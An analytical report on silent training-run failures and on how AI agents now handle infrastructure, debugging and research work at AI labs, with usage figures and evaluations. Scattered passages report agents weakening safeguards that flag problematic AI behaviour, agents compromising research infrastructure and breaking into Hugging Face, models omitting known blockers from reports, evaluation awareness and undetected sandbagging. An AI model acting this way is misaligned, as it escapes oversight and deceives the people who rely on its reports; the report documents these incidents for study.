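New kinds of training also need new recovery rules. In reinforcement learning, some machines run the model on tasks while others update it from the results. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that lets the first group keep working while the second recovers, whereas rules written for ordinary pretraining would have stopped both.

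### Failures without an error message

Most failures produce a clear signal, and ByteDance's ByteRobust system typically detected those within about a minute and located the cause in 2 to 15 minutes. Silent failures, in which a job stops making progress without crashing, slows down, or computes wrong numbers, give no such signal. ByteRobust took 93 seconds on average to recover from a common type of GPU error, but 71 minutes to recover from a NaN. Before the company automated more of this work, engineers spent over an hour and a half diagnosing one stalled job by hand.

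A stalled job writes nothing to its logs, so ByteRobust checks what each process is doing at that moment. Most healthy nodes will be at the same point in the program, and the system removes the group containing the nodes that are at a different point. When one job stalled during an evaluation, ByteRobust removed six nodes. Recovery did not require knowing the cause, so the run resumed long before days of background testing found that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

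Slow nodes are hard to find because chips in a training run wait for one another at every step, so a single slow one delays thousands and all of them look slow. Meta built tools that rank the most suspicious communications, and its engineers could usually find the slow node by investigating the first few. They also learned that training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because midday heat affected the chips. An engineer or agent new to the system could easily have spent an afternoon looking for a fault that didn't exist. At ByteDance, a diagnostic test accidentally removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency, which left them running slower than before.

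According to Wan and colleagues, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only about 70 per cent of GPUs that produce wrong numbers. In one case, the errors appeared only with a certain type of number, and only some of the time, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. It would therefore still be reasonable to suspect the hot node in the invented case, even though it had passed the standard hardware test twice.

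The same symptom can also come from hardware or from code. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 chips. Of 62 errors in which a program accessed memory it should not have, 41 came from code and 21 from infrastructure. Of 26 stalls, only five came from code. These proportions are useful for diagnosing the next case at ByteDance, but they could be quite different at a lab with different hardware and software.

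Even people who know a system well can fail to find silent software bugs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments, switching features off and replacing parts of the code, without making progress. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of operations. It corrupted a few rows of one table in the model when certain rare combinations of tokens appeared. In the first step after the error, the loss differed from its correct value by 0.00001. By the time the difference was visible in the loss curve, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers.

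OpGuard, the tool ByteDance and the University of Michigan built for such cases, compares the suspect run with a reference run that should perform the same calculation. It records a short fingerprint of the numbers at each operation and reports the first place where the two runs differ by even a single bit. Engineers first have to remove as much of training's normal, harmless variation as they can, such as differences in the order in which chips add up their results. In eight months, the tool helped diagnose 20 production bugs, 11 of them long-standing, and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. In a separate mode, it also detected more than 21 cases of hardware silently corrupting data.

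Missing system context is an unlikely explanation for the five lost days, because the developers were working on their own company's software. They lacked a measurement that could show where the error began. Better measurements of this kind would help an agent as much as they would help a veteran engineer, and both would need to know less about the system's history.

### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

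The best-known story of a silent bug comes from a 2025 OpenAI video in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to three of the people responsible for training GPT-4.5. The run had several seemingly unrelated problems, including a crash that occurred only about once in every hundred or thousand steps. In an excerpt quoted by Lockwood, a member of the team calls the crash "something very easy to dismiss" and says they pursued it as a matter of discipline.

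The team had built tools to distinguish hardware faults from corrupted data, machine learning mistakes and race conditions in its own code. The tools did not identify the cause, and several engineers spent a long time on competing explanations. The group voted on which was most likely. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the video, the correct explanation received the fewest votes. The bug was in the sum function of PyTorch, an open-source library widely used in the field.

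Few people voted for it, probably because addition is about the simplest thing the library does, and a fault there should have affected many other users. But OpenAI did most of its calculations with its own GPU programs and used PyTorch's versions only in unusual cases that mattered little for speed, so the run was reaching a part of PyTorch "that probably most people don't hit". According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), the function failed only with certain rare patterns of data, when it tried to access memory it should not have touched.

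An engineer found the error by reading through the code, including its less common paths. The team installed a correction to see what it would fix, and the other outstanding problems disappeared too, because they had the same cause.

Knowledge of OpenAI's own systems played a mixed part in finding the bug. Somebody had to realise that the run used the rare path, but an agent with access to the repository could have found that in the code. An agent might also have checked the unpopular explanations more patiently than a busy team, and the insiders' shared sense of what was likely was misleading. Their decision to keep looking is harder to hand over to an agent. One team member said that when something in the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine probably about half the time. An agent told to investigate every oddity would have wasted much of its effort, while one told to ignore rare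 crashes would have missed the bug.

OpenAI's engineers later made the opposite mistake in the company's data infrastructure by treating two bugs as one. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) recounts that neither they nor ChatGPT could find an explanation that fit all the crashes. They made progress after ChatGPT wrote a script that sorted a year of crash records by type. One type came from a single region and had a clear starting date, which led the engineers to one physical machine with a faulty processor. The rest came from an 18-year-old bug in an open-source library.

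The old bug could cause a crash only if a signal arrived within a window of about a tenth of a billionth of a second. The engineers first thought this too rare to matter, but a rough calculation changed their minds. The program received a signal about every hundredth of a second, so each use of the faulty code had about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. But a single overloaded server ran that code about 10,000 times a second, as a normal way of slowing down incoming data. That gives one crash every 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. The calculation is simple, but someone who didn't know how often this program ran the code would probably have dismissed the right answer.

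### What labs choose to publish

Published accounts are good evidence of what the work consists of and which parts rules can handle, but not of how often an engineer's knowledge of the system decided the outcome. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports three interruptions that needed significant manual work but does not describe them, so a reader cannot tell whether they required years of experience with the cluster or only permission to replace a switch. Its table also covers only faults that stopped the job, so it leaves out any slow node that people found while training continued, however long the search took.

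Selection also affects which cases get published. The GPT-4.5 bug makes a good story because the vote went wrong. People rarely give talks about the many times a veteran looked at a graph and named the cause at once, so the published cases may make insiders' judgement look worse than it is. They may also make it look better, since labs rarely describe bugs they never found. The papers on ByteRobust and OpGuard were written by the people who built those systems, and they naturally focus on cases the systems solved.

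Some failures are publicly known only through hearsay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel passes on a story that the original GPT-4 run went badly at first because its chips added up their results in a 16-bit number format. The mechanism is at least plausible. In such a format, the gaps between representable numbers grow with their size, so a running total of ones gets stuck at 2,048 because adding another one rounds back down to 2,048. But Patel gives no source and doesn't say who noticed the error or how.

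Public laboratories have less to hide from competitors. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches lessons from training runs on its Aurora and Polaris supercomputers to people who know such machines but may be new to language models. Such material gives conclusions but leaves out most of the search that led to them. The OPT logbook is still unusual in recording the work as it happened, and it describes a cluster from 2021. To measure how often expertise was decisive, a lab would have to log every incident in a recent run, including the dull ones, and note who solved it and what that person needed to know. Wan and colleagues come closest, having traced a month of incidents, but they record only whether code or infrastructure caused each one.

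## Records of agents working inside AI labs

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that agents generate extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by a person. From these logs, a lab can measure how much work agents do, sort it by type and estimate how often it succeeds. OpenAI published such figures in September and November 2026, which include some of the strongest evidence against the view that training infrastructure needs specialists.

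The September account covers OpenAI's whole research organisation. OpenAI calls everyone in it a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the figures do not separate research engineers from the rest. OpenAI also had a reason to present the numbers favourably. The previous autumn it had announced a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and in this account it said it had succeeded.

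### Three agent-workdays for each human one

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, including that of subagents, which agents start to handle parts of their tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

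That is about what one agent per researcher would log if it ran around the clock. An agent that monitored a training run day and night would account for nearly the whole figure without writing any code. A slow agent also logs more hours than a fast one doing the same job, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work agents complete.

Use also varies widely between researchers. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October both figures had more than tripled, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the running time for October.

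| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |
| Median daily use, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of daily use | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, derives that rate from a trend fitted to the spending data. OpenAI cautions that spending also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models or when the software around a model changes. But agents had become part of ordinary work by then. The Rundown AI reports that over two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once on an average day. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that only a little over 10 per cent of Codex users in general run three or more at once at some point in a week.

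Researchers also increased their use of agents faster than their colleagues did. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user's monthly output rose 56-fold in research, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Engineers may have started from a higher level, in which case the gap between research and engineering is weak evidence of whose work suits agents better.

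### What researchers ask the agents to do

OpenAI sorted this output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

System context should matter for both of the categories that OpenAI singles out for growth, technical help and run monitoring. A researcher who asks for technical help usually wants to know why something does not work on a particular cluster or codebase. Monitoring a run requires some idea of what is normal for it, such as the range of speeds that the SmolLM3 team had learned to expect. Researchers kept using agents for these jobs, which they probably would not have done if agents were useless without a veteran's knowledge. Token counts do not measure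 whether the answers were right, but repeated use by people who had colleagues to ask is some evidence that the answers were helpful.

The small share for planning is harder to interpret because plans are short. An agent can recommend stopping a training run in one sentence, while the code for an ablation may take thousands of tokens, so agents could influence many decisions while producing almost no planning text. According to The Rundown AI, researchers who discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main September model, credited those ideas to people, but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's November successor. A few such insights could matter more than a month of routine code. OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities is better evidence than the token count of how much agents influence decisions.

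### Fewer questions for the infrastructure teams

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that would not run from people who knew the systems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. The number of new posts per day also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Its researchers say that coding agents excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure.

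Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, makes the stronger claim in *The Work Now Within Reach* that teams use agents to solve infrastructure problems that once required specialist support. Her article promotes the company to customers and investors, and its evidence comes from the research organisation's account.

This evidence has an advantage over token counts and success rates because it records what people did when they needed help, without anyone having to judge whether an agent's answer was good. In August, researchers were running more experiments per person than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, which should have produced more questions for the support teams. Instead, human support fell as tokens for technical help grew, as one would expect if agents were taking over the questions.

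The result also counts against Naur's account of why programs are hard to hand over. In his factory-monitoring case, site programmers got stuck despite having full documentation and needed help from the fault-finders. Researchers at OpenAI were in a similar position to the site programmers, and the staff at office hours played a role like the fault-finders'. If agents can now answer such questions from the code and the logs, much of what the staff knew was already written down somewhere, and the hard part was finding and connecting it. That knowledge would then be either what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge or hardly tacit at all.

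The number of posts may also have fallen because the infrastructure became easier to use, or because researchers accepted workarounds from agents where a specialist would have found the underlying fault. A workaround doesn't show up in a support channel until it breaks. OpenAI presents the remarks about troubleshooting and office hours as anecdotes and gives no attendance figures. The channel count covers only top-level posts, not the replies. If easy questions disappeared and hard ones remained, the specialists' workload may have fallen by much less than the number of posts.

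Infrastructure specialists also do more than support researchers. A researcher whose job fails at launch can bring the problem to office hours, but when a training run on thousands of chips stalls at night, the engineer on call has to deal with it at once. Such problems could depend on veterans as much as ever even if researchers rarely used the support channel. The team that gave up its sessions evidently still had system improvements to make. The records support a narrower claim than Friar's, though still an important one: people who use a lab's infrastructure need its specialists less than they did in January 2026. Specialists can spend the time they used to spend answering questions on other work, but they also lose a way of learning what goes wrong.

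### How often agents succeed, and with how much help

For the September account, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and did not plot any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose across the groups, but people often had to help. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention, which is a correction or added instruction from a person while the agent was working.

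OpenAI's second account, *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. It used an updated method and estimated how often agents finished without any intervention. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Tasks that researchers delegated | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | March 2026 | 13% |
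| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026, TechRadar) reports that agents fail 75 per cent of complex inference coding tasks. That overstates the problem, because the 75 per cent includes tasks that an agent completed after a person stepped in. If more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed an intervention in October, as they had earlier in the year, the total success rate for that group would have been above 70 per cent, more than twice the published 35 per cent. This is a rough guess because the method changed, but it shows how much an agent's success can depend on a few remarks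 from a person.

Measuring how often the agent lacked system context requires knowing what those remarks contained, because a count of interventions treats different kinds of remark alike. An engineer might tell the agent that a setting switches off the code it is trying to fix, which is a fact about the lab. She might point out a mistake in its reasoning, which means the agent lacked ability. She might also have changed her mind about what she wanted, or she might only be approving a step the agent was not allowed to take alone.

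The 79 per cent success rate for monitoring runs is a poor measure of how many problems the agents caught, because it counts whole monitoring tasks. If 100 runs were each monitored for a day and 15 developed a fault, an agent that always reported that everything was fine would be right 85 per cent of the time. To judge whether agents can replace the person on call, one would need to know how many real faults they missed and how often they raised a false alarm. An agent could easily have dismissed the GPT-4.5 team's rare crash, for example, and it would have been right to dismiss most of the other crashes that looked like it.

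Inference code probably has a low rate for several reasons. The code has to produce correct answers and run fast on particular hardware, and small changes can damage quality in ways that are hard to see, as the bugs in Anthropic's Claude service showed. The work also requires knowledge of the lab's own hardware and custom programs. Researchers may also use scripts for the simple parts and give agents only the hard ones. The published rate is consistent with all of these explanations.

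Agents can be useful even with a low success rate. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, helped improve the company's serving software and cut the full cost of serving by 20 per cent. Attempts to make code faster are comparatively easy to check, since an engineer can time each version and compare its output with the old version's. She can discard three failed versions and still benefit from the fourth for as long as the code is in use.

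The simple rule for delegation gives the same result for ordinary tasks. At March's success rate, delegating a three-hour task saved time only if briefing and checking took less than 41 minutes. At October's rate, the limit was 83 minutes. For a six-hour task, it rose from 47 minutes to 126. An engineer who needs an hour to brief and check an agent could therefore expect to save time by delegating either task in October but not in March, even though agents in October still failed to finish more than half of such tasks unaided. Longer tasks allow more time for checking even though agents succeed at them less often. The calculation understates the benefit of delegation by assuming that a failed attempt is worth nothing, and overstates it by assuming that the check catches every failure.

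### Who chose the tasks and who judged them

OpenAI's success rates cover the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI warned that people may have changed what they assigned, so the rise since March may come partly from better agents and partly from better choices of task. The effect of task choice can be large. Suppose agents finish 60 per cent of routine two-to-four-hour tasks and 10 per cent of awkward ones. If routine tasks made up 26 per cent of what researchers delegated in March and 72 per cent in October, the success rate would double from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

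The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, and this harder work would have lowered the success rate and hidden some of the agents' progress. Researchers who know the systems well probably also know which tasks an agent will do badly, and keep those for themselves. Their knowledge then raises the agents' measured success rate even though the agents don't have it.

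The classifier that judges a session can also make errors. Unless OpenAI gives it more information than the session record, it lacks the same knowledge of the lab's systems as the agent. Suppose an agent adopts a faster but unsafe way of saving checkpoints that a team once rejected without leaving a note. The job runs, the tests pass and the researcher thanks the agent at the end. The classifier would have good reason to label the session a success. Only someone who remembered the old failure, or who looked again after two nodes had failed together, would disagree.

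OpenAI restricted the September analysis to tasks whose outcome it could establish, which protects against some of these mistakes. But the sample probably favours work with a clear end, such as a test that passes or a job that starts. An investigation into an odd loss curve that ends with "probably fine" is more likely to be excluded. Research debugging often ends this way, so agents' success at it is one of the things these figures measure least well.

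An agent can complete a task and still behave unacceptably along the way. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An engineer who knows why a safeguard exists will usually leave it alone, even when it is inconvenient.

### Comparable figures from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development work is led by its model Claude, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the company put this share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time involved and relies partly on ratings by Claude itself, so it has the same difficulty with AI judges as OpenAI.

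OpenAI's rates are percentages of delegated work only, whereas Anthropic's index covers the whole range of work. The index is therefore closer to the quantity in Amdahl's law, the share of working time that agents affect. If agents did that 26 per cent without taking any human time and nothing else changed, the remaining 74 per cent would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. Agents also help with tasks that people lead, so the real gain could be larger.

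Anthropic gives an example from its infrastructure in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude evidently had, or could find, the context it needed to fix the fault. One case doesn't show how often Claude gets this far, but it does show that a person may be involved to give permission even when the agent already has the knowledge it needs.

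Google has also published data on the tasks agents complete for its own staff, in the document that accompanies its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares Google's and OpenAI's data with forecasts based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. He measures the task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

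One would expect a gap of this size if missing system context were holding agents back, because requests from colleagues rarely include everything an agent needs, as benchmarks normally do. But the two kinds of horizon also differ in other ways. Real requests can be vague or change halfway, and OpenAI's November rates count a task as a failure if a person had to help. Horizons also depend on whose working time is used to measure them. If a job takes a veteran half an hour and a newcomer four hours, an agent that can do it will have a horizon eight times as long when measured by the newcomer's time. Naam has good evidence that benchmark forecasts exaggerate what agents do unaided at work, but it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from system context.

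### More activity and faster research

Agents have clearly increased the amount of code researchers produce, but it is less clear how much they have increased the number of experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets the charts in OpenAI's November account as showing that agent use rose roughly tenfold after July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher almost levelled off.

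If code had been the main obstacle to running experiments, the third curve should have risen with the other two. OpenAI says the supply of chips is another limit. Its available compute had grown a great deal since 2025, which may explain part of the earlier rise in experiments that coincided with the adoption of Codex. In July, OpenAI also temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the restrictions that followed may have kept later numbers down. Researchers could also be running fewer but better experiments. Still, the flat third curve is a reason to doubt that eight times as much code means an eightfold gain in productivity.

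Outside estimates of the overall effect are far smaller than the growth in use. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later made a more careful estimate. According to The Rundown AI, METR assessed Anthropic in November and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

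Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights another of METR's conclusions, that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) This is some evidence against veterans' knowledge of the systems being a hard limit on automation, but METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. A lab can also speed up for a while by giving agents all the work that needs little context, and reach the limit only when that work runs out.

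Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's figures should lower confidence in METR's result, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and a similar acceleration should have been visible at OpenAI. The comparison is fair, but experiments per person are only one input into progress, whereas the improvement METR measured is an output. METR (2026) had explained in July that such acceleration becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities, and that one then has to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and additional chips. It also warned that reports of AI's contributions are biased towards successes.

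### What labs could measure

Chan and colleagues proposed metrics in March 2026 to fill such gaps. They want companies and outside organisations to track how far AI has automated AI research, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work, and they want governments to support these efforts. They recommend using several metrics together because they consider no single one reliable enough. The table lists some of the metrics they suggest for companies and how much effort they think each would take.

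| Metric | What it could show | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount, use of compute, and capital's share of spending | Whether machines are taking a larger part in the work | Relatively low |
| Researchers' use of time | Where people go when agents take over a task | Moderate |
| Lists of permissions given to AI | What agents may do without asking | Relatively low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Whether agents respect limits on their work | Moderate |
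| Retrospective checks on oversight | How many errors got past human reviewers | Highest of the oversight metrics |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | What each can do under equal conditions | High |

OpenAI's November account covers part of this list. It compares agent use with the cost of human labour and estimates where researchers focus their effort. EconoTimes reports that contributions classified as safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, rose 77 per cent between January and September. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, to staff who moved into safety work and to the consequences of the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Changes in how people use their time therefore can't be attributed to agents without first considering other causes.

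Chan and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps combined across the industry. OpenAI has said the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It has a commercial interest in how such rules turn out, but publishing its own numbers first at least allows others to criticise them.

The retrospective checks would be especially useful for judging which tasks depend on knowledge of the lab's own systems. An engineer could sample infrastructure fixes that an agent made three months earlier, check which had since caused trouble, and ask whether a veteran engineer would have foreseen it. This would catch workarounds that neither the support channel nor the classifier reveals. A lab could also learn more from interventions if people recorded whether each one supplied a fact about the system, corrected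 a mistake, changed the goal or gave permission. OpenAI already counts interventions, so this would add little work.

Such checks need people who know the systems well enough to recognise an error. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose their detailed understanding of the code. The engineers who now correct agents at OpenAI mostly learned its systems before agents answered technical questions, and their successors may have had much less practice.

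## Tests of agents on research and infrastructure tasks

In everyday lab work, people choose which tasks to delegate and step in when an agent gets stuck. A test removes both influences by giving every agent the same tasks, information and marking scheme. But the test's designer also sets, often unintentionally, how much the tasks depend on knowledge of a lab's own systems. An agent may find everything it needs in one folder, or it may first have to work out how an unfamiliar organisation does things.

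Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that empirical data is lacking on which tasks are likely to remain difficult to automate. Some of the co-authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, so people inside AI companies probably lack this data too. Tests of agents could supply some of it, but their designers mostly aim to measure how capable a model is instead.

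### Self-contained tasks

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave people and agents the same seven machine learning engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster. Each task comes with a machine, starting code and a score to improve. METR scaled the scores so that the starting code got 0 and a strong reference solution got 1, and it collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, they scored about twice as high. Neither the experts nor the agents had worked with the code before, so the experts' lead with more time came from general skill and persistence, which agents of that time lacked.

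Those scores are now out of date, as is the result of *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven research competitions in which the best agent closed only 9.3 per cent of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry. That agent used an experimental Gemini model from December 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems of 2026 complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

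OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company published with the model in September, describes several newer tests of this kind. In the one called NanoGPT, an agent gets a single H100, a type of Nvidia GPU, and the training code for a small language model. It has to change the code so that the model reaches a target accuracy in predicting held-out text as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves:

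(t<sub>baseline</sub> − t<sub>trial</sub>) / t<sub>baseline</sub>

A result below 0 counts as 0. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which means it trains in about 28 per cent of the original time, or roughly 3.6 times as fast. Points get harder to earn towards the top of the scale. Going from 0 to 8 per cent requires cutting the training time by 8 per cent, but going from 72 to 80 per cent requires cutting the remaining time by more than a quarter. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

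PostTrainBench Lite covers post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to do useful tasks. The agent has five hours, one H100, internet access and a stock of public datasets. It chooses the data and the training method, and has to raise the model's score on one standard test of mathematics, programming or the use of software tools. There are 12 combinations of model and test, and one of the three models is the base version of Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The score compares the agent's model with the version that the original developers post-trained:

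(S<sub>trial</sub> − S<sub>base</sub>) / (S<sub>instruct</sub> − S<sub>base</sub>)

If the base model answers 20 per cent of the questions correctly and the developers' version answers 80 per cent, an agent that gets the base model to 65 per cent scores 0.75. Matching or beating the developers' version scores 1, and an AI judge gives 0 to any attempt in which the agent cheats, for example by training on the test questions. An agent that scores 1 has matched only a small part of the developers' work, because they had to make one model good at many things, while the agent has to improve a single score.

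NanoGPT needs hardly any system context, since the code is small and the agent can see everything that affects the result. OpenAI warns that success at it does not demonstrate an ability to design, derisk and operate frontier-scale pretraining runs. Meta's Llama 3 pretraining run had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a five-hour job on one chip has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an interruption, so an agent could take such tests thousands of times without encountering a hardware failure. On a single chip, it could also never encounter a slow node that holds up its neighbours.

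A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes a system that post-trained a model with 30 billion parameters and then, from start to finish, models with 120 billion and 550 billion. A-EVO Lab treats the two larger runs as evidence about infrastructure only. There was no public human result to compare them with, so they show that the system could complete the process at that scale but not that the resulting models were good. Completing the process matters most for infrastructure work, and it makes size alone a less convincing reason to expect agents to fail.

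A high average score can also hide a weakness in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including software engineering and the use of AI to improve AI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Each field had an average of 19 tasks, so a few unlucky attempts could change a model's result in a single field. Even so, a lab that chose its agent by the overall ranking could have made a poor choice for engineering work.

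### OpenAI's own chips and bugs

KernelGen 1P, another of OpenAI's tests, adds local knowledge to an otherwise self-contained task. Agents write kernels, the small programs that carry out one calculation on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware, which few engineers outside the company can have practised on. The agent gets a development environment, reference materials, and tests of correctness and speed. It must write a correct kernel that beats a baseline, without shortcuts such as moving the calculation to the host computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performs strongly.

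Knowledge that only one company has was therefore not a barrier once the agent had it in writing, unless OpenAI's internal code was already in the model's training data. In everyday work at OpenAI, agents finished only a quarter of inference and serving tasks without help. Those tasks are not identical to the test, but everyday requests rarely come with reference materials, a definite target and a test for every likely mistake. An engineer who knows the hardware has to prepare these, and the agent's score doesn't include the engineer's time.

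The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation draws more heavily on OpenAI's history. It consists of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI considers debugging a key skill because a bug can waste compute and delay testing an idea. It also expects agents to improve at debugging early, since many debugging tasks involve searching through large amounts of information but do not require new infrastructure.

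GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI sees the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol as a sign that the model is better at searching large codebases, inspecting experiments and identifying likely causes. With so few bugs, each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 88 per cent. The evaluation also includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. These tasks resemble monitoring more than the others do, because debugging usually starts after someone has noticed a problem.

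The bugs were hard for people who knew the systems, yet an agent without their experience found most of the causes. This is strong evidence that much research debugging does not depend on years at the company. But the way OpenAI chose the bugs probably makes familiarity look less important than it is. The test includes only bugs that took hours, so it leaves out any problem that a veteran recognised in five minutes because she had seen it before. To measure how much familiarity helps, OpenAI would have to add bugs that veterans solved quickly and newcomers did not.

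The test also leaves out bugs that nobody solved, because there would be no answer to grade against. An agent's persistence could be most useful on those bugs, as it might have been during the long search for the summation bug in GPT-4.5.

GPT-6 Astra's score was still below the level that OpenAI associates with "High" capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defined High in 2025 as being as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, is the first model it has released to the public that meets the High threshold, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The classification draws on more than one test, so it does not give a new debugging score, but GPT-6.2 Astra can probably solve some of the nine bugs that GPT-6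 Astra missed.

Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work, a behaviour that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a section headed "Blocker Deception". A score for solved bugs does not reflect this behaviour, but it matters a good deal when an agent lacks system context. If the agent reports that it could not find out whether a setting was active, a colleague can tell it in one line. Otherwise, the engineer has to discover the gap herself, and checking takes longer.

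Models may also behave differently in tests than at work. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising when it is being tested). OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, mostly in experiments that pushed it to evade monitoring. There is no sign that it did so on the debugging test, but a low score no longer proves that a model lacks ability.

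### Two tests that OpenAI retired

OpenAI introduced these tests with GPT-5.6 Sol to replace older ones, two of which had become unhelpful for opposite reasons. One was Monorepo-Bench, in which models had to reproduce code changes from a large internal repository. OpenAI dropped it because it was becoming saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish between models. To score that well, agents evidently learned enough from the repository to follow the conventions of a codebase that no outsider had seen.

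OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) consisted of 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. Models had to explain the cause of each problem using code and files from the affected run. OpenAI's models solved fewer than one in ten during 2025. OpenAI later found that some problems could not be solved under test conditions, which made it hard to judge the models' ability from the overall results.

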